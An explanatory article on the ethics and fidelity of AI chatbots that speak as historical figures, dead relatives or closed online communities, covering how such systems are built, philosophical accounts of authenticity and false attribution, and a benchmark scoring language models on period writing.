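# The ethics of using AI chatbots to simulate historical people and lost online communities

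## What is being simulated, and how the systems are built

Museums, schools, companies and private individuals now run AI chatbots that speak in the first person as people who have died, as people of a past period, or as members of online communities that have closed. One well-documented example is Digital Einstein, a talking animated figure from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. When a visitor sits down, a camera supplies the software with a description of them, and the figure starts to talk. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists some sample replies. One greets a guest with "You look ready for adventure in your blue shorts and white shirt", and another compliments Vancouver on its energy during SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. A language model composed these replies during the conversations, and none of them are quotations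 from Einstein, who died in 1955.

These simulations are chatbots that answer new questions in the voice of a person, a period or a community. Biographies, films and waxworks also portray the dead, but they are finished before the audience sees them, whereas a chatbot can answer questions that nobody foresaw. The makers work from the record, meaning whatever original material survives, such as letters, diaries, recordings, archived web pages and objects. Systems vary greatly in how closely their replies keep to that material.

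### Whom a simulation speaks for, and in whose words

Most simulations represent one named person. A historical chatbot, sometimes called a histobot, simulates a figure from history for the public or for pupils. A deadbot, or griefbot, simulates a private person who has died, mainly for those who knew them. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) calls both "digital ghosts" and distinguishes them along nine dimensions, including whether the maker began before or after the person's death, whether the person agreed, where the data came from, and who can alter or retire the system.

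Other simulations represent a period. A period model is a language model trained only on text written before a set date, so its replies reflect what people had written by then. It does not represent any particular person, though this is easy to forget. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) opens with a question about interaction with "someone from 1930", but later states that such a model is not a historical person and does not establish what people of the time believed. A community simulation, such as RetroChat, represents a group. One or more chatbots talk as the members once did, for instance on a forum that has shut down.

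Simulations also differ in whether they quote existing text or compose new sentences. The prototype that Qian, Oard and Chan describe in *Conversational Interaction with Historical Figures* answers questions to Ronald Reagan by quoting from 8,148 public papers, 2,902 diary documents and 248 interview transcripts. It splits the collection into passages of up to 300 words, ranks them against the question, and after about a minute shows the single sentence that fits best. It also lets the user read the surrounding text. Digital Einstein composes new sentences. Qian and colleagues expected a finished version of their own system to rewrite the retrieved text in Reagan's style, and they acknowledged that this would mean putting words in his mouth.

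The remaining difference is whether a chatbot speaks as someone or about them. Chen (2026), in *China’s Hubei Provincial Museum launches official AI guide fluent in 12 dialects*, describes a guide of the second sort. Visitors point a phone at a 2,500-year-old bronze sword and ask why it still looks sharp, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao explains in Wuhan dialect, without posing as the swordsmith. The same documents could be used to build a chatbot that speaks as Charles Darwin or one that speaks about him, and the choice matters most when the documents don't answer a question. A chatbot speaking about Darwin can reply that he never wrote on the subject, which a reader can check against the record. If a chatbot speaking as Darwin replies "I do not know", it is making a claim about what Darwin himself knew.

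### From laser discs to language models

Simulated conversations with historical people predate AI chatbots. When Richard Nixon's presidential library opened in California in 1990, a room called the Presidential Forum let visitors touch a question on a screen and watch the former president answer. It offered more than 280 questions and held over five hours of video on ten laser discs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Library Technology Lets Visitors ‘Interview’ Him*. Visitors who asked how he had decided to resign heard him recall, "I'm a fighter. I just didn't want to quit." All the words were his, but he had not always been answering the question on the screen. The makers sometimes looked for footage to fit a question and sometimes, one of them explained, wrote a question to fit a clip that sounded like an answer. A critic in the Los Angeles Times (1991) found the interaction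 one-way and compared it to choosing songs on a jukebox.

In 1998 Scott Stevens and Michael Christel at Carnegie Mellon University invented the Synthetic Interview, which answers a user's question by playing the closest match from a set of recorded clips of an actor. The first version portrayed Einstein, and the next portrayed Benjamin Franklin for a visitor centre in Philadelphia. The makers of the Darwin version, shown at the Carnegie Science Center in Pittsburgh from 2009 to 2015, explained their method most fully. *Charles Darwin Synthetic Interview* (Lampe, Kantorski and Pollock, 2018) describes how they asked nearly 1,000 people what they would like to ask Darwin and settled on 199 questions. They wrote the answers from his books, letters and notebooks wherever they could, cut them to the length of a modern sound bite, and had Darwin historians check the whole script before the actor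 recorded it. The system could not answer questions outside that script. A reviewer for NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, enjoyed the later app but regretted being unable to ask Darwin about the reviewer's own blog.

Qian and colleagues compared these systems with similar ones, including filmed interviews with Holocaust survivors and a figure of the playwright August Strindberg that could direct visitors to restaurants in Stockholm. People had built all of them by hand, with answers to the questions they expected.

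Private simulations appeared in the mid-2010s. Spitale and Germani start their history with the chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made in 2016 from the text messages of a dead friend, Roman Mazurenko. They continue with the "Dadbot", in which the journalist James Vlahos preserved his dying father's stories, and Project December, a website where users could set up a chatbot of anyone they liked. Project December drew wide attention in 2021, when the press reported that Joshua Barbeau had used it to talk with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. It ran on GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, so it needed no prepared answers.

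Museums have since taken up the same technology. *Generative AI in Art Museum Interpretation* (Wada, 2026) finds that art museums are increasingly using generative AI to explain their exhibits. *Μπορεί ένας πίνακας να μιλήσει;* ("Can a painting speak?", Orfanidou, 2026) reports on an experiment in which the Harvard Art Museums used generative AI to bring François Boucher's portrait of Madame de Pompadour to life. In September 2026, Google opened a "Talking Museum", which *Turning cultural artifacts into interactive learning companions* (Salway, 2026) presents as a way to chat with more than 190 artifacts.

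### Four ways to build a simulation

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in any stretch of text. Its makers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the estimates are good. To write a reply, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this training, a model only continues text, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish writing from before 1918, notes about its own model. It needs further training on conversations to become a model that answers questions. Makers of simulations use four main methods, which intervene at different points in this process.

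The simplest way to build such a chatbot is to write a persona prompt. These instructions tell a general-purpose model whom to speak as and how, without changing the model itself. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote such prompts for fifteen personas, ten of them historical figures, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* Their Darwin prompt places him in Victorian England around 1882, asks for the manner of a modest and careful naturalist, and limits what he may know. A 2024 chatbot of the film star Hedy Lamarr worked this way, as does the version of Digital Einstein that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Einstein prompt also includes the location, the time of day and the visitor's appearance.

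In retrieval, software divides the record into passages, finds those closest to the user's question, and adds them to the model's prompt along with the instructions. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an imitator that divides someone's past messages into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieves the 50 chunks most similar to the conversation so far. The prompt combines these with notes on the person's character, writing habits and life. The Reagan prototype only retrieves passages and shows them to the visitor.

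Developers can also train a finished model further on chosen text, so that its manner of speaking is stored in its parameters and no longer depends on the prompt alone. MonadGPT, which Langlais made in 2023, is a modern model trained further on old text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a period model for classical Chinese, distinguishes MonadGPT from true period models because a modern model with extra training still has everything it learned before. Another model can also write the extra text, in which case the chatbot learns that model's imitation of how the person talked. For each character in *BaiJia* (2024), a collection for simulating Chinese historical characters, GPT-4o-mini used a résumé to invent ten scenes, such as palace dialogues and literary debates, and wrote both the questions and the replies. Wampfler and colleagues trained the offline version of Digital Einstein on conversations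 that GPT-4o had written about 62 topics.

The most laborious method is to train a model from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of older English. Talkie, with a cutoff of 1930, is a larger model of the same type. Modern text-recognition software can insert present-day facts when it transcribes scanned pages, so Talkie's makers used older software. Conversational training can also introduce modern material, since there are no chatbot dialogues from 1913, so Luo and colleagues restricted every training reply to vocabulary from their historical documents. No individual has left anything near 54 billion tokens of text, so training from scratch can simulate the voice of a period but cannot, by itself, simulate a particular person's.

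### One question that the record does not answer

If a user asks a simulated Darwin whether the discovery of DNA would have changed his account of inheritance, the answer cannot come from Darwin's own views, because he died in 1882 and could have had no opinion. Where it comes from instead depends on how the simulation was built. The hand-built exhibit handled such questions openly by having a present-day scientist appear in the mirror above Darwin's fireplace and speak in the scientist's own name.

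Sturgeon and colleagues report that a model prompted to play Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA, even though its training text covered modern genetics at length. To see how deep the role went, they used truth probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it treats a statement as true or false. Prompting made the model give Darwin's name, birthplace and occupation every time it was asked, but hardly changed which statements the probes marked as true. They concede that the probes may be detecting something close to truth, such as how likely a sentence is to occur. Still, the finding fits a practical observation by Yakura and colleagues that telling a modern model to forget what came later does not reliably work, especially when the later knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. An answer might never mention DNA but still lean towards discrete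 units of heredity, because the model was trained on later genetics.

If a user asked a simulated Darwin about DNA, a retrieval system would find no mention of it in his writings but would still return the nearest passages, since a search for the 50 most similar chunks always returns 50 chunks. These would probably be passages in which he supposes that the body's cells shed tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs. A system that quotes would show one of these sentences, which is Darwin's own but answers a different question. A system that composes would work the passages into a reply about DNA and fill the gaps with the model's modern knowledge. The user could not tell which parts came from Darwin unless the system also displayed its sources.

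Further training would make the reply sound more like him. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 300 sample answers in character for each persona, and a judge's rating of how well its general outlook matched the persona rose from 59 to 87 out of 100. The probes again moved little. On their scale, from 0 for what the model treats as false to 1 for what it treats as true, mistaken beliefs of the persona's own day rose by only 0.05. When a challenger replied that many experts disagreed, the model stood by those beliefs 14% of the time. After a more intensive procedure, in which the model also trained on descriptions of itself written in character, it stood by them 62% of the time, and the rise on the probe scale was 0.12. So with enough further training, a model will argue for Victorian science with some persistence, while internally keeping most of its modern picture of the facts.

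A model trained from scratch on text up to 1882 would have no data on DNA, but if asked about it would most likely still reply fluently, perhaps treating the letters as somebody's initials. If the user explained the discovery, the model would produce a reply that was probable given the writing of the time. That reply could fairly represent how an educated Victorian might have reacted, or it could reflect the journalism and sermons that happened to survive in large numbers. Either way, the reply would represent the period, and presenting it as Darwin's would also require a persona prompt.

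### The dead and the absent

Many of the people whose posts are used to simulate a lost community can still be asked whether the replies do them justice, unlike Darwin. A forum that closed fifteen years ago had members who are now middle-aged and may not know that anyone is using their old posts. The absent are people like these, who are alive but take no part in the simulation. Their position differs from that of a living person who does take part, such as the actor William Shatner, who recorded answers about his own life for the company StoryFile. According to Live Science's *William Shatner 'AI' will chat with you*, the software chooses among those recordings.

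Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, treats AI clones of the living and the dead as one phenomenon, since both borrow the reputation of a real individual. But several differences matter for the questions that follow. Living former members of a lost online community can come across the simulation, recognise a turn of phrase, and object. A chatbot that talks as they did at nineteen may voice opinions they gave up long ago. There are many of them, often known only by a pseudonym, and they are unlikely to agree with one another. The law also treats the living and the dead differently, and Spitale and Germani point out that the European Union's data protection regulation does not cover the data of the dead.

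Simulations of one person, like those of closed forums, can use the words of people who had no part in making them. A log of text messages contains the words of at least two people, and when a mourner builds a deadbot from one, the dead person's correspondents may still be alive. *Who are you?* partly addresses this by removing identifying details from each conversation before indexing it. Archived letters also have recipients, though for someone of Darwin's generation they are dead too.

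## What authenticity can mean for a simulated voice

One former forum member might object to a simulated post by saying "I never wrote that", and another by saying "I would never have written that". A simulation can be open to one objection without the other, but both members could reasonably call the post inauthentic, because people use "authentic" to mean several things.

In *Authenticity in Art* (2003), the philosopher of art Denis Dutton recommended asking "Authentic as opposed to what?" whenever the word is used. His example is the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers are genuine van Meegerens. By the same reasoning, a reply from Digital Einstein is a fake Einstein remark but a genuine product of GPT-4o. Windsor and García-Carril Puy (2026), in *Authenticity in aesthetics*, argue that calling something authentic asserts that it really has a feature it is purported to have,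 and that the context determines which feature. For a simulated voice, "authentic" could refer to at least four features.

### Origin, likeness, expression and experience

Words have authenticity of origin if the person wrote or spoke them, which a dated letter or a recording can settle. Dutton calls this nominal authenticity, the correct identification of an object's origins, authorship or provenance. Words have authenticity of likeness to the degree that they resemble what the person said or, judging from the record, would probably have said. They have authenticity of expression if they convey the person's own mind. This is close to what Dutton calls expressive authenticity, which a work has when it truly conveys what a person or a society believes and values. Words have authenticity of experience if they feel to the user as though they come from the person.

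The words a person writes usually express what they mean, but people can also adopt words written by others or write words they don't mean. A president who delivers a speech drafted by an aide makes the statement his own, while a job applicant may write every word of a letter and mean few of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we are sometimes inclined to think that a person's thoughts and actions are not really their own, and so do not express who they are.

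Origin also has a material side, which the critic Walter Benjamin described in the 1930s in *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*. In his account, which Tate summarises, an original artwork exists in only one place and carries marks of its history, such as wear and changes of owner. Even a perfect copy lacks these, and Benjamin called what it loses the aura. He also saw a gain, because a photograph or a recording can reach people wherever they are. This account fits a scanned letter well, since the scan loses the paper but can travel anywhere. It doesn't apply to a sentence that a chatbot composes, because that sentence isn't a copy of any original.

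A simulated voice can feel authentic even when it isn't based on the person's own writing. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) held sessions with 16 bereaved people, who first described the personality and way of talking of a dead relative or friend. A researcher gave GPT-4 these descriptions, not an archive of the dead person's writing, then lightly edited its replies and passed them on by chat after a delay of 60 to 90 seconds. Each participant spent about 20 minutes with a version that spoke as the dead person and about 20 with a version that spoke about them. One man said of the first-person version that "it felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa".

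Participants cared more about tone than about facts. One man stopped believing in the simulation of his stepfather after one greeting his stepfather would never have used, although it had the facts of his life right. A woman accepted "mija" from her simulated grandmother but not the other Spanish phrases. The participants had volunteered to try such a system, and each used it in only one session, so their reactions may not be typical or lasting. Their objections are still useful evidence about likeness, because they had known the people being simulated. Nobody alive remembers Darwin, so visitors who find a simulated Darwin convincing are comparing him with portraits, films and a general idea of Victorian manners.

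### A chatbot that only quotes

Fredric Kurzweil was a Viennese pianist and conductor who fled to the United States in 1938 and died in 1970. He kept his papers, and his son Ray, an inventor and futurist, stored them for about 50 years. Ray and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, digitised them and built a chatbot the family calls Fredbot. NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023) lists lecture notes, love letters, writings on music and letters seeking employment among the thousands of documents. A user types a question, and the software returns relevant lines that Fredric wrote.

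In their Aeon essay *Chatbots of the dead*, Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story call a chatbot that replies with a person's existing words "selective" and one that composes new sentences "generative". Morris and Brubaker (2024) make the same distinction in *Generative Ghosts*. They use the term "generative ghosts" only for systems that produce new content in character, including comments on events after the person's death.

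Every sentence from Fredbot therefore has authenticity of origin, but it may not be an authentic answer to the question asked. Suppose that Amy asked the chatbot whether Fredric loved her, and it returned a line from a letter to his wife. Fredric would have written every word, but the line would be false as an answer to Amy, because he died more than a decade before her birth. The Nixon library's makers faced the same difficulty when they wrote questions to fit their clips. The words lose the time and place to which they belonged, which is close to what Benjamin thought a reproduction loses. A designer can restore much of that context by displaying the date and recipient beside each line.

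Expression is also uncertain. Kurzweil and Story point out that cover letters and family letters are written in different voices, and that a builder must decide which letters to include. A Fredbot weighted towards job applications would sound stiffer than one weighted towards love letters, though both would quote him accurately. Ray, who was well placed to judge the likeness, told NPR that the answers were "something similar to what I remember he would have said". Amy, who never met her grandfather, called the chatbot "a reflection of him".

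A quotation can at least be checked against its source. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited the public documents of 93 systems connected with memorials and digital personas. In their view, output can clearly be traced to what the person supplied when a service preserves the person's own stories or infers a reply from a small set of messages, but not when it generates fluent speech with no visible source. They warn that even when output can be traced, the public documents may not reveal how a system retrieves or selects its material.

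### A simulator that is never wrong

When a chatbot composes freely, none of its sentences has authenticity of origin. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) places Project December at this end of the range. Such a chatbot can still be authentic in likeness, which benchmark scores are meant to measure, and in experience. A composed sentence can also state a view that the person really held, as when a simulated Darwin explains that the body's cells shed tiny particles. That sentence accurately reports what Darwin thought but does not express his mind, because he was not communicating anything when the software produced it.

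A simulated voice can closely resemble the original. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes DigiDan, a version of GPT-3 that Strasser and several colleagues trained further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Experts found it difficult to tell its answers to philosophical questions from Dennett's, and people without philosophical training did no better than chance. Dennett himself considered such replicas counterfeits. The team deleted DigiDan after he died, as they had agreed with him.

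Suppose the program answered any question, in any circumstances, with exactly the words Dennett would have used. Users could hardly ask for a better experience, but would the program be asserting anything on his behalf?

A person who asserts something puts it forward as true and is answerable for it. They can be asked for their reasons and can take the statement back. Predicting someone's words, however accurately, does not make that person answerable for them. A woman may know for certain how her husband would vote, but she does not cast his ballot by announcing it. Similarly, a perfect simulator provides only a reliable report of what Dennett would have said. Historians would welcome such reports, but each would concern a conversation that never took place.

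Authority to speak for someone comes from appointment rather than accuracy. A lawyer with instructions to settle can commit a client to terms the client would not personally have chosen, while a stranger who guesses the client's wishes exactly cannot commit the client to anything. A person can also adopt words that someone else wrote, as a president does when delivering an aide's draft. While Dennett was alive, he could have made a reply from DigiDan his own statement by reading it and declaring that he stood by it, but he can no longer do so. Someone might announce in advance that whatever a program produces after their death should count as their word, and this might well give its replies some standing. But that standing would come from the announcement, so an inaccurate program would have it too.

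One way to resist this conclusion is to argue that a program could be part of a person. Karpus and Strasser build on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning links such as memory, belief and intention, which can hold to a greater or lesser degree. They suggest that if the right kind of links held between a person and a program, the program could be a genuine extension of the person. A program linked to Dennett in this way might be able to make assertions as part of him. But the thought experiment requires only that the words match. An enormous table listing every question with its correct reply would meet that requirement, and it would have no beliefs or intentions to connect with anyone's.

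There is also probably not always one thing the person would have said. Darwin's reply to a question about DNA might depend on whether he had heard a one-sentence explanation or spent a year reading about it, and on whether a bishop or a close friend was asking. Someone has to choose these circumstances before a simulated answer can be correct, and no surviving document can confirm that answer if the question arose only after the person's death.

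Who produced a text can matter even if nobody can tell the difference. Philosophers of art have debated a similar point about perfect replicas since the mid-1960s, according to Giombini's *Perceiving Authenticity* (2019). In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton imagines a listener who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt until he learns that engineers sped it up. The sound is unchanged, but the listener had been admiring something he thought a pianist had done. Dutton concludes that a forgery misrepresents an achievement as well as an origin. He adds an example from John Dewey, in which an object that people took for a primitive artefact turns out to be a natural accident. Dutton observes that people can still call it graceful, but no longer witty. If a perfect simulator of Oscar Wilde produced a new epigram, readers could enjoy it, but it would be a mistake to admire Wilde for it.

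### The argument from false attribution

If even a perfect simulator does not assert anything for the person, its first-person replies seem to credit that person with statements they never made. The argument can be set out in three premises:

1. A first-person sentence presented under someone's name attributes a statement to that person.
2. When a chatbot composes the sentence, the person has not made that statement.
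3. To attribute to people statements that they have not made is false attribution, even if the statements suit them.

First-person answers that a chatbot composes under a real person's name are therefore false attributions, even when they are historically accurate. Better training data would not fix this, since none of the argument's premises depend on the chatbot making mistakes.

Paraphrase gives some reason to doubt the third premise. Historians describe Darwin's beliefs in words he never used, and nobody accuses them of misquoting him. But a historian paraphrases in the third person, so readers know the wording is the historian's. Writing "I believe" under Darwin's name removes that signal. A system that rewrites a passage from the record can restore it by showing the original alongside, which largely answers the objection. The objection still applies fully when the record contains neither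 the words nor the view.

The argument does not show that false attribution is always wrong. Dutton describes forgery as intentional misattribution, usually for profit, and most makers of simulations have no such intention. Much depends on whether anyone ends up with a false belief about who said what, and defenders of simulated voices have their best reply on this point.

### Fiction, theatre and the speeches in Thucydides

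Their reply rejects the first premise. An actor playing Julius Caesar says "I" without attributing any statement to Caesar, because the actor and the audience both understand that it is a play. If a chatbot is a similar kind of performance, its sentences belong to a character based on the person and don't misreport what the person said.

Kurzweil and Story make this case in detail. They borrow the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea of a prop, a real object that prompts people to imagine something and partly determines what they are to imagine. A letter from 1967 works this way when Amy reads it and pictures her grandfather opening it. In their view a chatbot is another such prop, and talking to one resembles participatory theatre, in which spectators help to make up the scene. They reject the idea that a chatbot should stand in for the dead person, and they don't want designers to aim for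 maximum realism. They suggest that a chatbot could occasionally break character and ask how well the portrayal matches the user's memory. This follows the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who deliberately interrupted the audience's absorption so that they could think about what they were watching.

Invented speech also has a long history outside the theatre. Thucydides, in *On Inventing Speeches*, a passage from his history of the Peloponnesian War, admits that neither he nor his informants could remember speeches word for word. He therefore gave his speakers words that were "in my opinion demanded of them by the various occasions", while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what they had said. Classicists have argued since the nineteenth century about how these two aims fit together. According to *Reason and necessity*, an article on some of the debates in his book, he gave speakers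 the arguments he thought they should have used, to serve historical truth. If this is a legitimate way to write history, inventing first-person speech cannot always be deceitful.

The comparison holds only in part. Thucydides told his readers what he was doing, chose every sentence himself, and was reconstructing speeches that people had actually given. A chatbot that discusses DNA as Darwin invents the occasion as well as the words, and usually nobody reads the reply before the user does. Kurzweil and Story concede that chatbots do not make conscious choices about how to portray a character, but argue that the makers and users do, by selecting the documents and shaping the conversation. This is persuasive for Fredbot, whose makers spent months or years working with the papers. It is much less persuasive for a museum visitor or a pupil who opens a ready-made Darwin without knowing what its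 instructions contain. Kurzweil and Story also distrust prefabricated chatbots.

The fiction defence works when everyone involved shares the pretence and a visible author answers for the portrayal. Whether users share the pretence is partly an empirical question. Spitale and Germani ask whether a griefbot is a benign illusion, like imagining what the dead person would say, or a knowingly false persona that soothes pain. Manning and colleagues' sessions offer some support for the benign reading. The researchers had explained that the system was a simulation, and one participant said, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'"

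In the same study, several people began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as speaking about their relative. A woman whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death thanked the first-person version for keeping the promise. She may have been playing along, as people do when they talk at a graveside, or she may have felt that something had really happened. The transcripts do not show which, but they suggest that wording and labels alone do not determine how people understand a simulation.

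The defence fails outright when a simulated sentence reaches people who don't share the pretence. Someone who sees a screenshot of a simulated Einstein praising a product has not agreed to pretend. The defence also fails when the speaker's words are meant to count as evidence. Kozlovski and colleagues describe an Arizona court case in which the family of Chris Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage shooting, created an AI rendering of him. It told the defendant, "I believe in forgiveness", reportedly from a script by Pelkey's sister. Unlike most chatbot replies, that script had a human author. But a court hears victim impact statements as sincere testimony, and his sister could sincerely testify only to her own belief that he would have forgiven the defendant.

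A school that offers a simulated Darwin to teach pupils what he thought is claiming accuracy, so it cannot excuse wrong answers as fiction. Historical novelists can mix fact and invention because readers expect invented dialogue and can consult an author's note. Companies that sell simulations may make it harder to defend them as fiction. Shi and DiFranzo note that providers may market quoted, inferred and freely generated speech alike as a continuation of the person, which invites users to take the simulation as real.

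### Re-enactment and the fusion of horizons

The philosopher of history R. G. Collingwood offers a different way to think about what an authentic encounter with the past would be. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he argued that historians understand past actions by re-enacting the thoughts behind them. To understand why a Roman emperor issued an edict, a historian must reconstruct the situation as the emperor saw it, consider the possible ways of dealing with it, and think through the reasons for the one he chose. The historian also criticises that reasoning along the way. Collingwood held that the historian thinks the same thought again, though in a different context.

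On this account, authenticity depends on the inquirer's own thinking, which a fluent reply does not replace. A user who gets the evidence Darwin had and has to argue about it with a simulated Darwin comes nearer to re-enactment than one who asks why species change and accepts the answer, even if none of the simulation's sentences are Darwin's own. Building a simulation can have this effect too. Amy Kurzweil told NPR that searching and transcribing her grandfather's papers had helped her understand him better, and she and Story suggest that building a chatbot may matter more than the finished product.

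Collingwood's theory applies best to deliberate reasoning. He doubted that historians could re-enact mere sensation or feeling, so his theory is a poor guide to griefbots, whose users often want warmth more than argument. Critics have also asked whether anyone can think the same thought as an ancient Roman while knowing so much that the Roman did not.

Hans-Georg Gadamer built his own theory around that difficulty. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he used the word "horizon" for everything a person can see from a particular historical position. He argued that readers cannot step out of their own horizon and into that of an old text. Understanding comes when the two horizons meet and the reader's view changes, which he called a fusion of horizons. If Gadamer was right, no simulation could reproduce a past voice without the influence of the present, so this limitation is not specific to chatbots.

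Gadamer insisted that an interpreter should bring out the tension between a text and the present instead of smoothing it over, so his account does not excuse every anachronism. A text's words stay fixed, so they can keep contradicting what readers would like them to mean. A chatbot composes each reply to fit the question, so the user may mostly encounter present-day assumptions in period language. The synthetic Darwin in Pittsburgh kept the difference between past and present visible by leaving questions about later science to a living scientist.

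## How faithfully language models represent the past

Of the four senses in which a simulated voice can be authentic, likeness, or fidelity, is the one that researchers can test against the historical record. A biography is enough to check whether a simulated Darwin gives the right date of birth. But most of what a chatbot writes can't be checked this way, and its likeness is hard to judge because it consists of sentences that someone at the time might or might not have written.

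### Why fidelity is hard to measure

No native speaker of the English of 1880 is alive to judge whether a model's imitation of it sounds natural. People who have read a lot of period prose are the closest substitute, but they often disagree. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had six people compare pairs of machine-written answers and choose the one that better fitted a given historical setting. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed only two-thirds of the time, though the team had deliberately included many close pairs. In earlier work, the group found that readers can tell a real passage from an imitation when they see the two side by side, but are less reliable when they rate a passage on its own.

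Many questions have several good answers. A liberal British politician of the early 1840s could have said many things about the "necessaries of life", so a simulation is not wrong merely because its answer differs from the surviving speeches.

Small differences in wording can matter too. A medical textbook of 1888 states, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver" of blood flow. Every word of the modern sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960, an anachronism few readers would notice. Unlike "real cause," it also allows for other causes.

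### How Chronologic works

Underwood and colleagues dealt with these problems by taking nearly all their correct answers from period texts. Their benchmark, Chronologic, compares models on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, letters, newspapers, textbooks, trial records and novels. The team drew books at random from a large scanned collection and rejected those by well-known authors, whose words a model might have memorised. They then added books with perspectives that a random draw would mostly miss, such as books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they blanked out 60 obscure names and asked four models to fill them in. The models failed in all 240 attempts.

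About two-fifths of the questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence, and nearly a third ask for a new passage or a line of dialogue. The rest test knowledge, reasoning or whether the model admits ignorance when it should. One of these asks, from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. These antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information".

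Every question states a context, because people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now. One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, and specifies a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist. Basu wrote that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous minute on education. An 1882 report for the colonial government described Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. The report's answer fits the Victorian period, but it is wrong for a question that specifies Basu's book.

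For 520 of the simpler questions, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as judge, comparing the candidate's answer with the real one, both unlabeled. The candidate passes if the judge rates its answer at least as good. In trials with known answers, the judge passed 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 4.2% of right ones.

The other 346 questions, including every request for a new passage, need partial credit. For each one the team collected one or more real answers and three to seven distractors, meaning wrong or weaker answers from other books, from people or from language models. A newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared every pair and picked the answer that fitted the context better. The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. It gives each answer a strength, θ, such that

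P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA))

Two equally strong answers each win half the time, and an answer one unit stronger than the other wins 73% of the time. A candidate's answer goes through the same comparisons and gets its own θ. A curve converts the difference between that θ and the average for the real answers into a score, with an average real answer scoring 90 out of 100. The team chose 90 because the curve can approach 100 but never reach it.

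One question, about a US Army engineer writing on coastal forts in 1861, asks whether rifled guns would soon replace smooth-bore ones. The two real passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, an average of about 2.87. GPT-4o's answer has a strength of −1.65, about 4.5 units below that average, which the curve converts to a score of 16. The answer ended with the prediction that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which presumed an outcome still in doubt in 1861. Claude Opus 5's imitation did far better, at 1.34, and almost matched the weaker real passage.

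The team trained two smaller models to score style separately. One estimates when a passage was written. Its estimates for genuine passages are typically off by about 17 years, so the team ranks each answer by estimated date among real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. If a language model wrote exactly like the period, its answers would spread evenly through those rankings, and it would score 100. The other classifier estimates whether a person or a language model wrote the passage, and the team turns its estimates into a score in the same way.

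### What the models scored

The table shows results for five commercial models and Talkie, the period model with a cutoff of 1930. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge | Date style | Human style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
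| GPT-4.1, further trained on period prose | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

Current models have nearly mastered the questions about knowledge and missing text. They do worse at writing new passages, which is what a simulation mostly does. The best model scores 71.7 on this task, while real answers score 90. The gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is not significant, because the team counts only differences of about 11 points or more. In the team's comparison with human readers, every ten-point difference in score adds five percentage points to the chance that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. A reader choosing between GPT-5.6 and GPT-4o, released two years earlier, would therefore prefer GPT-5.6 about 73% of the time.

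GPT-6 Astra almost perfectly matches the style of a given date, but the classifier for human style easily identifies its prose as machine-written. A passage can have the vocabulary and syntax of 1884 and still have traits common to text written by language models. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the human-style score much weight because further training raises it easily. Training GPT-4.1 on period prose raised that score from 11.9 to 88.4, but its score for missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9. Tuning a chatbot until it sounds human could therefore make it less accurate.

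The team also tested whether the stated contexts make any difference by shuffling them among the questions, so that GPT-5.4 might answer as the wrong sort of writer. Its scores fell by 6 points on missing text, 7 on knowledge and 14 on new passages, so the model does use the context. But even with the wrong context it scored 54.3 on new passages, well above GPT-4.1 with the right one. Much of a good score therefore seems to come from writing plausible old prose on the subject, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking.

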